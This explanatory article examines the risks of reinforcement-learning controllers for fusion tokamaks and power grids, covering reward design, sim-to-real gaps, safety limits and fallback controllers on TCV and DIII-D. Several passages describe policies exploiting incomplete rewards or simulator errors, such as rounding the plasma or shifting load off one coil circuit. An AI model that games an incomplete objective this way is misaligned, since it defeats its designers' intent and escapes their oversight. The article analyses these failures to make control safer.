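# Risks of AI control of essential infrastructure: fusion plasmas and power grids

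## How a learned controller runs a physical plant

Automatic controllers run much of the equipment that modern life depends on. They hold the voltage in a town's power lines steady, keep turbines at the right speed and, in fusion laboratories, keep an extremely hot gas away from the walls around it. Engineers usually design these controllers by hand, using equations that describe the equipment. In reinforcement learning (RL), a computer program instead tries out commands, receives a score for the results, and adjusts itself to raise the score. RL controllers have run the magnets and heating of experimental fusion machines, and many more have run simulated power grids. The risk depends partly on the training, but also on things that have little to do with machine learning, such as how fast the equipment moves and what hardware stands between a command and its effect.

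### The control loop

Every controller repeats a cycle. Sensors measure the plant, the engineering term for the physical system under control. The controller computes a command from the measurements, and an actuator, such as a power supply or a switch, carries it out. The sensors then measure the plant's response, and the cycle starts again.

The standard conventional controller is the PID controller, short for proportional, integral, derivative. It starts from the error e, the gap between the value the operator wants and the measured one, and adds up three terms:

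command = Kp × e + Ki × (sum of e over time) + Kd × (rate of change of e)

The Kp term counteracts the present error. The Ki term builds up for as long as an error lasts, so it removes small persistent offsets. The Kd term damps fast movements. An engineer tunes the three gains, and a colleague can predict the controller's behavior fairly well from their values.

An RL controller puts a trained function, the policy, in the same place in the loop. The policy is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell how it will behave by inspecting its parameters. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a network with 266,280 parameters that ran TCV, a Swiss fusion machine.

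### Training by reward

*Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) defines vocabulary for a fusion machine that applies equally well to a grid. Time runs in steps. At each step the plant is in some state, and the sensors measure only part of it. The policy receives an observation (the sensor readings together with the targets) and returns an action, the command. The plant then moves to its next state, and a reward function scores the outcome with a number r, which is higher for better outcomes. The steps continue until a time limit or an abnormal condition ends the run, which is called an episode.

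Training searches for the policy π that makes the expected discounted sum of rewards as large as possible:

π* = arg max E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

E stands for the average over everything random, such as sensor noise. The discount factor γ is greater than 0 and at most 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. Degrave and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps ahead counts 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps ahead counts for almost nothing. Their controller takes a step every 0.1 milliseconds, so 100 steps last a hundredth of a second, compared with more than eight hours for a grid controller that decides every five minutes.

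Because the objective is an average, the highest-scoring policy can still fail badly in a few rare episodes. The reward also only approximates what the designer wants. When Degrave and colleagues rewarded only a steady position and current, training produced a policy that made the plasma rounder, which removes its main instability. This was a sensible solution to the problem as posed, but an experimenter who needed a tall plasma would have had to include height in the reward.

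As Tracey and colleagues note, the deployed controller does not compute the reward it was trained to maximize. The network turns measurements into commands, and it has no internal score that would show when the results become bad by the designer's standards. Someone has to build that monitoring separately.

### Why training happens in a simulator

Early in training a policy is close to random, and even later the training procedure adds random variation to its commands to find better ones. Such commands could cause blackouts on a live grid or damage the walls of a fusion machine. Training on the real plant would also take far too long; Tracey and colleagues trained their policies on 1,000 copies of a simulator at once. Archives of past operation are a poor substitute because, as Degrave and colleagues point out, they contain little or nothing about plasma shapes that nobody has made before.

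The drawback of training in simulation is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between the simulator and the plant. One way to measure its effect is to subtract a policy's score on the plant from its score in the simulator. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) attributes part of the gap to sensing and timing. Simulated observations tend to be complete and exact, while real ones have missing data, and most simulators apply commands instantly, while real machinery lags.

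A controller can perform far worse on a real system than in simulation. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) reports a test on a physical benchmark platform for networked devices, with scores scaled against human performance. An agent trained in simulation scored about 11.6 in its simulator and less than 0.03 on the real system. Those figures can't be assumed to apply to a grid or a fusion machine, but they show that a very high simulated score is not enough evidence to expect even modest real performance.

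Careful preparation narrows the gap between the simulator and the real machine. Degrave and colleagues built measured delays, sensor noise and power-supply offsets into their simulator. They also randomly varied uncertain properties of the plasma, such as its electrical resistance, in each episode, so the policy had to cope with a range of plasmas. The policy then ran on the real machine without further training, which is good evidence that the method works on that machine within that range.

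Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a controller was trained in and those it operates in. It overlaps with the sim-to-real gap, but it can occur even if the simulator was flawless. For example, if a grid gains several solar farms and loses a power station, a policy trained on last year's power flows will receive measurements unlike any in its training. The operator can then infer little from the policy's good record about how it will respond.

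### The two plants

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have come loose from its atoms. Physicists stretch the plasma vertically because a tall cross-section keeps heat better than a round one, but the stretching also makes the plasma unstable. Without active control, any vertical displacement grows exponentially (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*). Roughly speaking, coils above and below the plasma pull on it, and a small drift towards one coil strengthens that coil's pull and weakens the other's.

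If control fails, the plasma runs into the wall. *On the feasibility of model-based feedback control of vertical instability growth rate* (2026) lists the consequences as large heat loads and electromagnetic forces on the wall and the structures inside the vessel. This is one route to a disruption, a sudden loss of confinement that can damage a large machine. Conventional controllers track the plasma's height, but according to the same paper, the height can stay exactly on target while the plasma becomes steadily harder to hold, because changes in its shape or internal current do not show up as displacement.

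On a power grid, the controller must keep many quantities within limits at once. The voltage at each point, expressed as a fraction of its nominal value ("per unit", or p.u.), must typically stay between 0.95 and 1.05. Each line also has a thermal limit, and line loading is the flow on the line divided by that limit. Above 1, the line is overloaded. It heats up, sags, and may have to disconnect, which shifts its power to neighbouring lines that can overload in turn. Engineers predict how an action would affect these quantities by running a power flow, which calculates voltages and line flows from the power entering and leaving the grid.

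Controllers on a power grid often share limits. *PowerGridworld* (Biagioni, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) simulates three buildings on one connection point, each with its own controller. If each controller manages only its own building's comfort, the shared voltage can fall below its limit when solar output drops suddenly during heavy demand, so all three controllers must help keep it up.

Of the two plants, only the power grid is essential infrastructure today. The tokamaks that learned controllers have run are experiments and supply no electricity. Only a laser facility in California has released more energy from fusion than the process needed, as Shankland (2026) acknowledges in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, written on behalf of a company that is building a tokamak to do the same. In July 2026 Realta Fusion lit bulbs with electricity drawn straight from a plasma,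 but its device is not a tokamak and produced no net power, according to Stan (2026) in *Realta Fusion powers a bulb straight from its reactor*. World Nuclear News' *EU launches fusion energy strategy* (2026) summarises the European Union's first fusion strategy, which aims to have the rules and funding for a first generation of plants in place by 2034. TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) quotes the director of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, who expects commercial reactors around mid-century.

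A tokamak accident today would destroy a laboratory's machine but wouldn't cause a blackout. The experiments matter because they use learned policies to control real hardware that is fast and unstable, whereas most of the evidence about learned grid control comes from simulation.

### How long there is to decide

The TCV controller issues new commands every 0.1 milliseconds, and the network has half that time for computation. It has to be this fast because the plasma is vertically unstable. In the most stretched shape that Degrave and colleagues report, the instability grew at 1.4 kHz. If that figure means 1,400 per second, an uncorrected displacement grows by a factor of 2.7 every 0.7 milliseconds, or about seven control steps. A drift of one millimetre would reach ten centimetres in a little over three milliseconds.

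Rounder plasmas leave more time to respond, but still not much. When Degrave and colleagues stretched a plasma to only 1.44 times as tall as it was wide, the growth rate was 150 Hz, so a displacement would take about 7 milliseconds to multiply by 2.7. A person needs about 200 milliseconds to react to a flash of light.

The controller makes 10,000 decisions per second, too fast for a person to supervise. People can set the limits beforehand, decide when the learned policy takes over from a conventional controller, and study the recordings afterwards. Any protection the machine needs during the run must also be automatic.

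Rerouting power on a grid is slower. An overloaded line takes time to heat, so an operator considering a switching action typically has minutes. Simulators can use even longer intervals. One step lasts an hour in CityLearn, a package for training controllers of buildings' energy use that Biagioni and colleagues compare with their own. A few minutes is enough time for a person to read a proposed action, run a power flow on it and refuse it, but may not be enough to work out why a policy proposed something unusual. At one decision every five minutes, an operator would face 288 proposals a day. When a line short-circuits, however, protective relays disconnect it within a fraction of a second, without an operator's involvement.

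### Three degrees of authority

A learned system can advise an operator. It can also set targets for conventional controllers, or command the equipment directly.

A program that only gives advice leaves the decision to a person or an existing controller. *On the feasibility of model-based feedback control of vertical instability growth rate* describes a model-based program on EAST, a Chinese tokamak, that estimated in real time how fast the vertical instability would grow. The estimates served only as advisory signals. This safeguard depends on how carefully the advice is reviewed, because an operator who approves every suggestion without reading it has effectively handed control to the program.

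*A tutorial on inversion-based shape control with design application to NSTX-U* (Wai, Boyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a conventional design that is a useful model for target-setting. An upper controller calculates what currents the magnet coils should carry, and a lower one adjusts the voltages until the currents match. A learned policy could replace the upper controller. The lower controller could still reject a current beyond a coil's rating, but it would track a bad target within the rating as closely as a good one.

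Under direct command, the policy controls the actuators with no intermediate layer. On TCV, it sends voltage commands to all 19 control coils, and no separate controller handles position or shape. This arrangement gives the policy the most freedom to find good solutions but provides the fewest points at which errors can be caught.

### Penalties and limits

Designers can write a limit into the reward or build it into the plant, and the difference is easy to lose in a paper's description of "constraints". PowerGridworld's building example uses a soft penalty, a cost in the reward for breaking a limit. Leaving aside how the three controllers share it, the penalty on the common voltage v is:

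−λ × [ max(0, v − upper limit) + max(0, lower limit − v) ]

Inside the band, both terms are zero. Outside it, the penalty is the size of the breach multiplied by λ, a large number. With illustrative values of λ = 1,000 and a lower limit of 0.95 p.u., a voltage of 0.94 p.u. incurs a penalty of 10 points. If preventing that drop would reduce comfort in the buildings by 12 points, the policy that maximizes this reward lets the voltage fall. A larger λ makes such trade-offs rarer but cannot rule them out in situations that training did not cover. The deployed controller does not compute the reward, so the penalty does not directly constrain its actions at run time.

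Degrave and colleagues used a stricter version, in which a simulated episode ended with a large negative reward whenever the policy broke an operating limit such as the maximum coil current. On the real machine, this training also gives the policy only a learned tendency to stay away from the limit.

An enforced limit applies at run time, whatever the policy returns. For example, the power supply for the vertical-control coil on EXL-50U, a Chinese tokamak, has a minimum and a maximum voltage that no command can override. A safety filter enforces limits in software by blocking or replacing any action predicted to break one. A fallback controller is a simpler, trusted controller that takes over when the learned one misbehaves.

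Enforcing a limit protects only the quantity being limited. A voltage limit keeps the power supply safe, but the plasma is lost if holding it requires more voltage than the limit allows. A safety filter also needs a model to make its predictions, and that model can have the same errors as the simulator used to train the policy.

### Ways to fail

Six kinds of failure are worth watching for in any controller of this sort:

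- If the simulator is wrong, commands that steadied the simulated plant can unsettle the real one.
- A wrong reward lets a policy score well by doing something that its designer would have rejected.
- In unfamiliar conditions, past performance is no longer a guide to what the policy will do.
- Where several controllers share a grid, a policy that learned alongside one set of partners can fail when an operator replaces some of them.
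- Faulty measurements can lead a sound policy to send the right command for a situation that does not exist.
- A missing fallback turns any of these errors into a loss of control, because nothing else is ready to take over.

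## Shaping the plasma in the TCV tokamak

TCV (Tokamak à Configuration Variable) is a research tokamak in Lausanne with a vessel 1.5 metres high and about half a metre wide. It was the first tokamak where a controller trained by reinforcement learning held a plasma by feedback. Degrave and colleagues, a joint team from the AI laboratory DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, published the result in 2022. A year later Tracey and colleagues, a team that included several of the same people, tried to fix the method's main weaknesses. Other tokamak groups have since adapted the approach these two papers introduced, in which a policy trains in a physics simulator and then runs on the machine unchanged.

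In conventional control of a plasma's shape, engineers calculate before an experiment the coil currents that should produce the shape. They then design separate PID loops for the plasma's vertical position, radial position and current, and make sure the loops do not interfere with each other. Another loop corrects the shape. No sensor measures the shape directly, so this loop depends on a program that calculates the plasma's outline from magnetic measurements many times a second. Engineers must redo much of this work for each new shape.

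On TCV, one neural network replaced all of these programs. At each step it receives 92 measurements: 34 from wire loops that sense magnetic flux, 38 from magnetic field probes and 20 of coil currents. It also receives the targets for that step, and it returns 19 voltages, one for each control coil, 10,000 times a second. This design is simpler, but the controller is harder to understand. In the slides *Control of tokamak plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Felici (2022), one of the project's leaders, contrasts the "black-box agent" with conventional controllers, whose parameters usually have a clear relation to their performance.

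### Turning objectives into a reward

The designer first lists target values for quantities that might include the plasma's current, its height relative to its width (the elongation) and the positions of 32 points along its outline. The list may also include X-points, where the magnetic field that shapes the plasma drops to zero and the plasma's edge crosses itself. Physicists use an X-point to direct the plasma's exhaust to a chosen part of the wall. A plasma shaped this way is called diverted, and one that rests against the wall is called limited.

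The training program converts each error into a score between 0 and 1. In the version that Tracey and colleagues set out, the designer picks a "good" error, which earns the full score, and a "bad" one, which earns 0.1. Their formula simplifies to:

score = 2 / (1 + 19^u), where u = (error − good) / (bad − good), with a maximum score of 1

The original settings for the outline were 5 millimetres for good and 5 centimetres for bad, so an error of 2 centimetres scores 0.55.

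The program then combines the scores x₁, x₂, … into one reward, using weights w₁, w₂, … for their importance:

reward = Σ wᵢ xᵢ e^(αxᵢ) / Σ wᵢ e^(αxᵢ)

With α at zero this is an ordinary weighted average, and a negative α shifts the emphasis to the lowest score. If three equally important objectives score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, their plain average is 0.67, but with α = −5 the reward is only 0.24. Raising the worst score to 0.3 would lift the reward to 0.35. Raising one of the good scores to 1.0 would slightly lower the reward, which is an artifact of the formula. A policy trained this way gains little by giving up one objective to perfect another.

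Degrave and colleagues used this formula or a geometric mean, which has a similar effect. According to Felici, the team chose the objectives by trial and error before finding one reward function that worked for most cases.

### A simulator with hidden variations

The simulator, FGE, models the coils and the vessel wall as electrical circuits, and the plasma as a body of electric current in which inward magnetic forces balance outward pressure. It is a free-boundary simulator, which means that it calculates where the plasma's edge lies instead of taking the edge as given. This is necessary for training a controller to shape the plasma.

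FGE does not calculate how heat and current spread through the plasma, so it takes three properties as inputs: the plasma's pressure relative to the magnetic pressure, how strongly the current concentrates at the center, and the plasma's electrical resistance. At the start of each episode, the training program drew these uncertain values at random from ranges based on past TCV experiments, then kept them fixed until the episode ended. The policy did not receive the values, so it could not specialize in one plasma.

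Tracey and colleagues report that a typical step of this simulation takes about two seconds to compute, so simulating one second of plasma, or 10,000 control steps, takes more than five hours. Degrave and colleagues therefore ran 5,000 simulators in parallel, and training generally took one to three days.

### A large critic and a small policy

The training algorithm, maximum a posteriori policy optimization (MPO), is an actor-critic method that trains two networks together. The critic estimates the discounted reward that will follow a given command in a given situation. The actor is the policy, and training shifts it towards commands with higher estimates from the critic.

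Only the policy has to run on the tokamak, so the critic can be large and slow. The critic had 718,337 parameters, about 2.7 times as many as the policy. Unlike the policy, it also had a memory that carried information from one step to the next. The memory matters because one set of measurements does not determine what the plasma will do next. The plasma's resistance and pressure are hidden, and commands take effect after a delay, but a record of recent steps contains clues to the hidden quantities and the delayed effects.

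To check this explanation, Degrave and colleagues trained policies with a memoryless critic about the size of the policy. These policies performed notably worse. Enlarging the memoryless critic to 3.4 million parameters did not eliminate the difference, so the benefit came mainly from memory rather than size.

### From the simulator to the machine

During training, the policy explores by choosing each coil's voltage at random from a range it computes. On the machine, it uses only the center of the range, so the same inputs always produce the same voltages. The engineers removed the parts of the network used only for exploration and compiled the rest, together with the experiment's targets, into a program that a desktop-grade processor can run within 50 microseconds. They tested the timing of every compiled policy before using it.

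A conventional controller starts the experiment by forming the plasma and holding its position and current. The policy then takes control of the coils at a preset moment called the handover, 0.0872 seconds into the main demonstration.

The team calls the transfer "zero-shot" because the network's parameters did not change after training. The term is accurate about the network, but it could suggest that everything worked at the first attempt. In slides presented in 2023, Degrave and colleagues reported that stability required several rounds of reward design, and that the simulator needed upgrades before training produced a successful policy. A group with a new tokamak would probably need a similar period of adjustment.

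### How closely the plasma followed its targets

In the main demonstration, the policy took control of a plasma, raised its current from 110 to 150 kiloamperes (kA) and stretched it. It then moved the plasma 10 centimetres vertically, diverted it and returned it to its starting condition for shutdown. The team considered it reasonable for the current to be off by up to 5 kA and the outline by up to 2 centimetres. Other experiments tried more difficult shapes. The table gives root-mean-square errors, a kind of average that gives large errors more weight.

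| Experiment | Current error | Outline error |
|---|---|---|
| Main demonstration | 0.62 kA | 0.75 cm |
| Plasma 1.9 times as tall as wide | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm |
| Shape proposed for ITER, with added heating | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm |
| Negative triangularity | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm |
| Snowflake | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm |

ITER is the large international tokamak under construction in France. A plasma with negative triangularity has a cross-section shaped like a backwards D. A snowflake plasma has two X-points close together, which spreads the exhaust over more of the wall. The position error was larger for the snowflake's X-points, at 3.7 centimetres, than for its outline.

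All the outline errors are below 2 centimetres. The calculation that recovers the outline after an experiment is accurate only to about 1 centimetre, so the differences between the rows deserve little weight. The heated plasma is perhaps the best evidence for the training method. FGE does not model heating, but the policy had trained on plasmas at many different pressures, and it kept control when the pressure rose.

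The team also tried "droplets", two separate plasmas in the vessel at once. The policy held both for the full 200 milliseconds of the test while raising the current in each. Degrave and colleagues think conventional methods could probably do the same, but only after a great deal of engineering. With RL, they changed the simulated starting condition and wrote a reward for steady positions and rising currents, but did not specify the droplets' shapes. The simulated droplets had no pressure, but this simplification did not matter over the 200 milliseconds.

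### How fast control can be lost

A small vertical displacement z₀ of an unstable plasma, if nothing corrects it, grows as

z(t) = z₀ × e^(γt)

where γ is the growth rate. The time to grow from z₀ to z is therefore ln(z / z₀) / γ. At the tallest plasma's 1,400 per second, a displacement of 1 millimetre reaches 1 centimetre in ln(10) / 1,400 seconds, which is about 1.6 milliseconds or 16 control steps. At the main demonstration's 150 per second, the same drift takes about 15 milliseconds, or 154 steps.

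Small delays are therefore expensive. Each 0.1 millisecond step without a correction enlarges the displacement by 15%. If the controller stopped for 5 milliseconds, the displacement would grow about 1,100 times, and a tenth of a millimetre would become 11 centimetres. (The formula is reliable only for small displacements, but a plasma that has moved that far is probably beyond recovery.)

The same arithmetic applies to any backup controller. If a monitor switched to the backup only after the plasma had moved 1 centimetre, the plasma would move another 1.5 millimetres in the next step. The backup would have to be running already, with up-to-date measurements, and the coils would need enough spare voltage to stop the motion.

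### Teaching the policy what to avoid

Excessive coil current was one of several conditions that ended a simulated episode with a penalty. Felici also lists a plasma too far from its target and a failure of the simulator to find a solution. Another condition concerned the edge safety factor, the number of times a magnetic field line at the plasma's edge circles the torus the long way for each turn the short way. Low values make a disruption more likely. The simulator took five small steps for each command and checked the conditions at every step, so even briefly crossing a limit between two commands ended the episode.

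Degrave and colleagues used the same tools to keep the policy away from conditions that FGE models poorly, a technique they call "learned-region avoidance". Without it, training could settle on a strategy that works only because of an error in the simulator. But the designers have to know where the simulator is wrong, because they can't penalize the policy for exploiting an error they haven't noticed.

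The team did know about one fault in TCV's power supplies. When the current in a coil changes direction and the controller requests too low a voltage, the supply can get stuck and deliver no current for an extended period, which is serious because the plasma can be lost in a few milliseconds. The fault was hard to simulate, so the designers penalized currents near zero in the reward. When a current has to change direction, the trained policy requests a high voltage, which moves the current past zero quickly. The fault never occurred in training. The policy avoids it because engineers had seen it on the real machine and penalized the conditions that cause it.

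### What the rewards left out

When the reward covered only position and current, the policy made the plasma rounder, a mild example of the effect of an incomplete reward. This happened on the real tokamak, and anyone who wanted a tall plasma would have seen the problem in the first recording.

A second omission was harder to see because the plasma still behaved as intended. TCV has two ohmic coil circuits, which drive current through the plasma as one winding of a transformer drives current through the other. Early rewards did not encourage similar currents in the two circuits, and the resulting policies tended to use other coils in place of one of them. This put electromagnetic forces on the machine's structure. The team added a reward for keeping the two currents close together.

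The second case is more worrying for a plant that people depend on. Every quantity in the reward looked right, but the problem was in a part of the machine that the reward did not cover, so an operator who watched only the controlled quantities would have found nothing wrong.

### When a stricter reward helps

The original reward gave full marks to any outline error under 5 millimetres, so training had no reason to reduce the error further. Tracey and colleagues tested a stricter version, with zero as the good error and 2.5 centimetres as the bad one. The scoring formula gives these values:

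| Error | Original score | Stricter score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 2 cm | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 5 cm | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 10 cm | 0.004 | 0.00002 |

The researchers began with a simple simulated task, holding a fairly round plasma in the shape it already had at the handover. The stricter reward cut the average outline error over five training runs from 0.57 to 0.20 centimetres.

The same approach failed on the snowflake, where the policy has to create two X-points and then bring them together. The strict scores applied to the X-point locations, and policies trained with them from the start typically never got the second X-point into place. Their average X-point error was 1.2 centimetres, compared with 0.67 for the original reward, and their outline error was 4.5 centimetres, compared with 1.1.

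The table shows why. Early in training, an X-point is likely to be far from its target. Moving it from 10 centimetres away to 5 raises the original score by almost 0.1 but the stricter one by less than 0.006, so the stricter score gives the policy hardly any information about which changes help. The combined reward adds to the problem because it depends mostly on the lowest score. A better outline might help the policy discover how to create the X-point, but while the X-point score is near zero, improving the outline barely changes the combined reward. The simple task avoided this problem because the plasma started where it was supposed to stay.

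Tracey and colleagues solved this by training in two stages. They first trained a policy with the original reward until it could make a snowflake, then continued with the stricter one. The X-point error fell to 0.29 centimetres. Extra training without the stricter reward reduced it only to 0.54 centimetres, so most of the gain came from the new reward. The outline was slightly less accurate than with extra training alone (an error of 0.85 centimetres compared with 0.72), but the difference was not statistically significant.

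Gradually tightening the reward brought no significant improvement on the simple task. The suspected reason is that the critic has to estimate future rewards while their definition keeps changing. Exploration also tends to decline as training goes on, which leaves less chance to adapt.

The original and stricter rewards both favor smaller errors. Tracey and colleagues note that in theory many such choices should lead to nearly the same best policy. In practice, one choice produced precise control and another produced a policy that could not do the task, because training took different paths. A reviewer therefore can't tell from the reward function alone which result training produced.

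The difficulty of discovering new maneuvers also explains much of the training time. On the main demonstration task, the total reward rose to about 80 out of 100 and typically stayed there for days until the policy learned to divert the plasma. Splitting the episode into three parts, with some simulators starting in the middle or near the end, cut the time to reach a reward of 96 from 40 hours to about 10. However, coil currents reset at the start of each part, so a policy could learn to drive them hard without facing the later consequences. Some simulators therefore still ran the whole episode, and a test on TCV showed no such effects.

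### Correcting a lasting error

Some quantities on TCV settled slightly away from their targets. The 2022 policy had no equivalent of the integral term that a PID controller uses to remove such errors, because it had no memory and responded only to its present inputs. A policy with memory could compute the accumulated error, but it would be more likely to adapt to peculiarities of the simulator that the real machine does not share.

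Tracey and colleagues instead calculated the error history outside the network and supplied it as an extra input. For the plasma current, the input at step t is the average of all errors so far:

average error = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_t) / t

Unlike a sum, which could grow very large, an average stays within a convenient numerical range. In simulation, the extra input considerably reduced the lasting error in the current, but the errors in the shape were slightly larger.

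The input differs somewhat from an integral term. The average responds slowly late in an experiment. If the current were perfect for 10,000 steps and then ran 1 kA off target for 1,000, the average would show an error of only 0.09 kA. The network's response to the input can also take any form that scored well in training. More generally, Degrave and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that integral control nominally removes a steady error, but that with RL there is no certainty of this when something outside disturbs the plasma.

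### Targets the policy had not trained on

Operators often want to vary an experiment slightly, and Tracey and colleagues measured how much variation a trained policy tolerates. They took a policy for the main demonstration task, which scored 98.5 out of 100 in simulation, and lowered the target position of the plasma without further training. A shift of 2 centimetres reduced the score to 97.3. At 10 centimetres it fell to 84.7, and at 20 centimetres to 33.5, because the policy no longer diverted the plasma. Changes to the target current did less harm. Raising it by 10 kA reduced the score to 94.7, and lowering it by 50 kA reduced the score to 76.7.

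The policy returns voltages for any target, with no indication when the target is unlike those it was trained on. Simulating a new target first costs much less than an experiment and would have revealed the failure at 20 centimetres, though this check misses any failure that the simulator cannot reproduce.

### The stricter policies on the real machine

Three controllers performed the simple holding task both in simulation and on TCV. The table gives their outline errors.

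| Controller | Simulation | TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier controller | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| Updated training software, original reward | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Updated training software, stricter reward | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

The updated training software improved the results both in simulation and on the machine. The stricter reward halved the simulated error again, but the policy trained with it did worse on the machine than the one trained with the original reward. Its real error was almost five times its simulated error. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's resistance during that experiment was near the edge of the range used in training, and that the stricter policy may have been less robust to the difference. The error started low and grew during the experiment, which fits their explanation. Each controller was tested in only one experiment, so chance could also explain the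 ranking. Still, the result is a reason not to choose between controllers by their simulated scores once those scores are already good.

In the snowflake experiment, the policy moved the two X-points from 34 to 6.7 centimetres apart, with an X-point error of 1.74 centimetres, about half that of the comparable 2022 experiment. Then the plasma began to oscillate vertically, and its edge switched back and forth between the two X-points. The oscillations grew, and the plasma disrupted 0.58 seconds after the handover. The 1.74-centimetre error covers only the time before control was lost, so the comparison with the 2022 experiment doesn't reflect the disruption.

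### Protecting the machine

TCV continued to run experiments after the disruption, but a larger tokamak might not have been able to. In their 2022 paper, Degrave and colleagues write that their controllers were trained to avoid conditions associated with disruptions but "are not guaranteed to avoid plasma disruptions". If a tokamak cannot tolerate certain kinds of disruption, they advise a separate layer of protection, such as a simpler fallback controller or an interlock.

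An interlock shuts equipment down when a measurement crosses a limit. It can protect a coil from too much current, but it cannot control an unstable plasma, and switching off the coils would certainly lose the plasma. A fallback controller has to keep the plasma under control, or at least end it safely, so it must be able to handle any shape the policy has created.

This requirement conflicts with one of the main attractions of RL, which is that it can produce new plasma shapes without the work of designing a conventional controller for each one. A shape without a conventional controller has no ready fallback, and building one for the droplets would have meant doing the engineering that RL had made unnecessary. A cautious operator could limit learned control to shapes from which a conventional controller is known to recover, but would lose some of the method's flexibility.

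Other groups soon adopted the approach. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) lists magnetic control by RL on four more tokamaks: DIII-D in the United States and EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U in China. The EXL-50U work directly tested RL against PID control. A separate project at DIII-D trained its policy on recorded data instead of a physics simulator. Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025) reports an agreement to test how DeepMind's software could help operate SPARC, a tokamak that the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building.

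The magnetic controller on DIII-D worked alongside more conventional equipment than the one on TCV. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) describe a policy that can take over mid-experiment, which let them test it at the end of other scientists' runs. DIII-D's conventional vertical-stability loop, which acts 20,000 times a second, can stay on alongside the policy. In one experiment, they switched the loop off partway through, and the policy held the plasma without it until the end.

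## Steering plasma away from tearing instabilities at DIII-D

The TCV policies were trained in a simulator built from the laws of magnetism, but some instabilities take far too long to simulate for that approach to work. *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy trained instead on the predictions of a neural network fitted to records of past experiments. The policy was run on DIII-D in San Diego, the largest magnetic fusion facility in the United States, where it had to keep the plasma's pressure high without setting off a tearing instability.

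### How a plasma tears

Magnetic field lines in a tokamak wind around the ring of plasma on nested surfaces. On the surface where the safety factor q equals 2, every line returns to its starting point after two turns the long way and one the short way. A magnetic disturbance with the same pattern can build up there. Because the plasma has some electrical resistance, the lines can then break and reconnect into a set of separate loops called a magnetic island. Heat crosses an island easily, so the pressure at the center falls as the island grows.

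In the classical theory, an island grows when a quantity called Δ′ is positive. It compares the relative slope of the magnetic flux ψ on the two sides of the surface, where x is the distance from it:

Δ′ = (1/ψ)(dψ/dx) just outside − (1/ψ)(dψ/dx) just inside

High-pressure plasmas can tear even when Δ′ is negative. Their pressure drives part of the plasma's current, and an island interrupts that current, which makes the island larger. This "neoclassical" tearing needs a seed, a magnetic disturbance big enough to start it. Smaller instabilities can supply the seed.

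An island normally rotates with the plasma. If it slows down and locks to the wall, a disruption often follows. In DIII-D discharge 193207 (a discharge, or shot, is one run of the machine, lasting a few seconds), tearing began at 3.25 seconds, the island locked at 3.40 and the plasma disrupted at 3.80. Seo and colleagues call tearing the leading cause of disruptions and warn that even a few disruptions could permanently damage the inner surfaces of ITER. Under ITER's standard operating plan, islands lock easily because the plasma rotates slowly and the low edge q of about 3 puts the q = 2 surface close to the wall. In those conditions, a controller that responds only after an island appears often acts too late.

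### A predictor fitted to past experiments

*Multimodal Prediction of Tearing Instabilities in a Tokamak*, by Seo, Conlin and colleagues, describes the predictor behind the policy. It takes five profiles of the present plasma: electron density, electron temperature, rotation, q and pressure, each at 33 points from the center to the edge. It also takes 11 proposed settings for 25 milliseconds later, including the heating power, the plasma current and several measures of shape. It predicts the normalized pressure βN and the "tearability" at that later moment. βN scales the pressure by the magnetic field, current and size of the plasma, and tearability is a score between 0 and 1 for how likely tearing is.

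The training data came from 8,505 discharges between 2011 and 2022, cut into about 640,000 moments. Tearing was rare in these records, so the researchers repeated the unstable examples until there were as many of them as stable ones. The resulting predictor scores a random unstable moment higher than a random stable one about 91% of the time. A tearability of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance of tearing, because the repetition made unstable moments much more common in training than they are on the machine.

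In discharge 193207, the score rose 250 milliseconds before the tearing began. Discharge 193208 had almost the same settings but did not tear, and its score stayed near zero. The predictor did less well on discharge 193211, where the score was close to 1 from about 2.5 seconds but tearing did not begin until 3.8 seconds. Seo, Conlin and colleagues explain that a high score means the plasma is ready to tear, but tearing begins only when there is a seed. Seeds are irregular and develop much faster than the 25-millisecond prediction step, which limits how accurate any predictor of this kind can be.

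The US Department of Energy's *AI Tackles Disruptive Tearing Instability in Fusion Plasma* (2025) wrongly describes the training environment as a simulation of plasma physics. The environment was a network fitted to data. This matters for safety because a physics simulator still follows its equations in conditions that nobody has tried, while a fitted network's predictions there are based only on its data.

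### Rewarding pressure up to a threshold

The policy's reward depends on the predicted pressure βN, the predicted tearability T and a threshold k that the designers choose:

R = βN, if T is below k

R = k − T, otherwise

With k = 0.5, a command that leads to a predicted pressure of 2.3 and a tearability of 0.4 earns a reward of 2.3. If a stronger command raises the pressure to 2.5 but also raises the tearability to 0.6, the reward is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, which is 2.4 points lower.

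Above the threshold k, the reward can be improved only by lowering the tearability, while below it only pressure counts, so a tearability of 0.49 is as good as 0.01. The best policy therefore raises the pressure until the tearability is just under the threshold. The formula has no deduction for uncertainty, so only the choice of k can allow for errors in the predictor.

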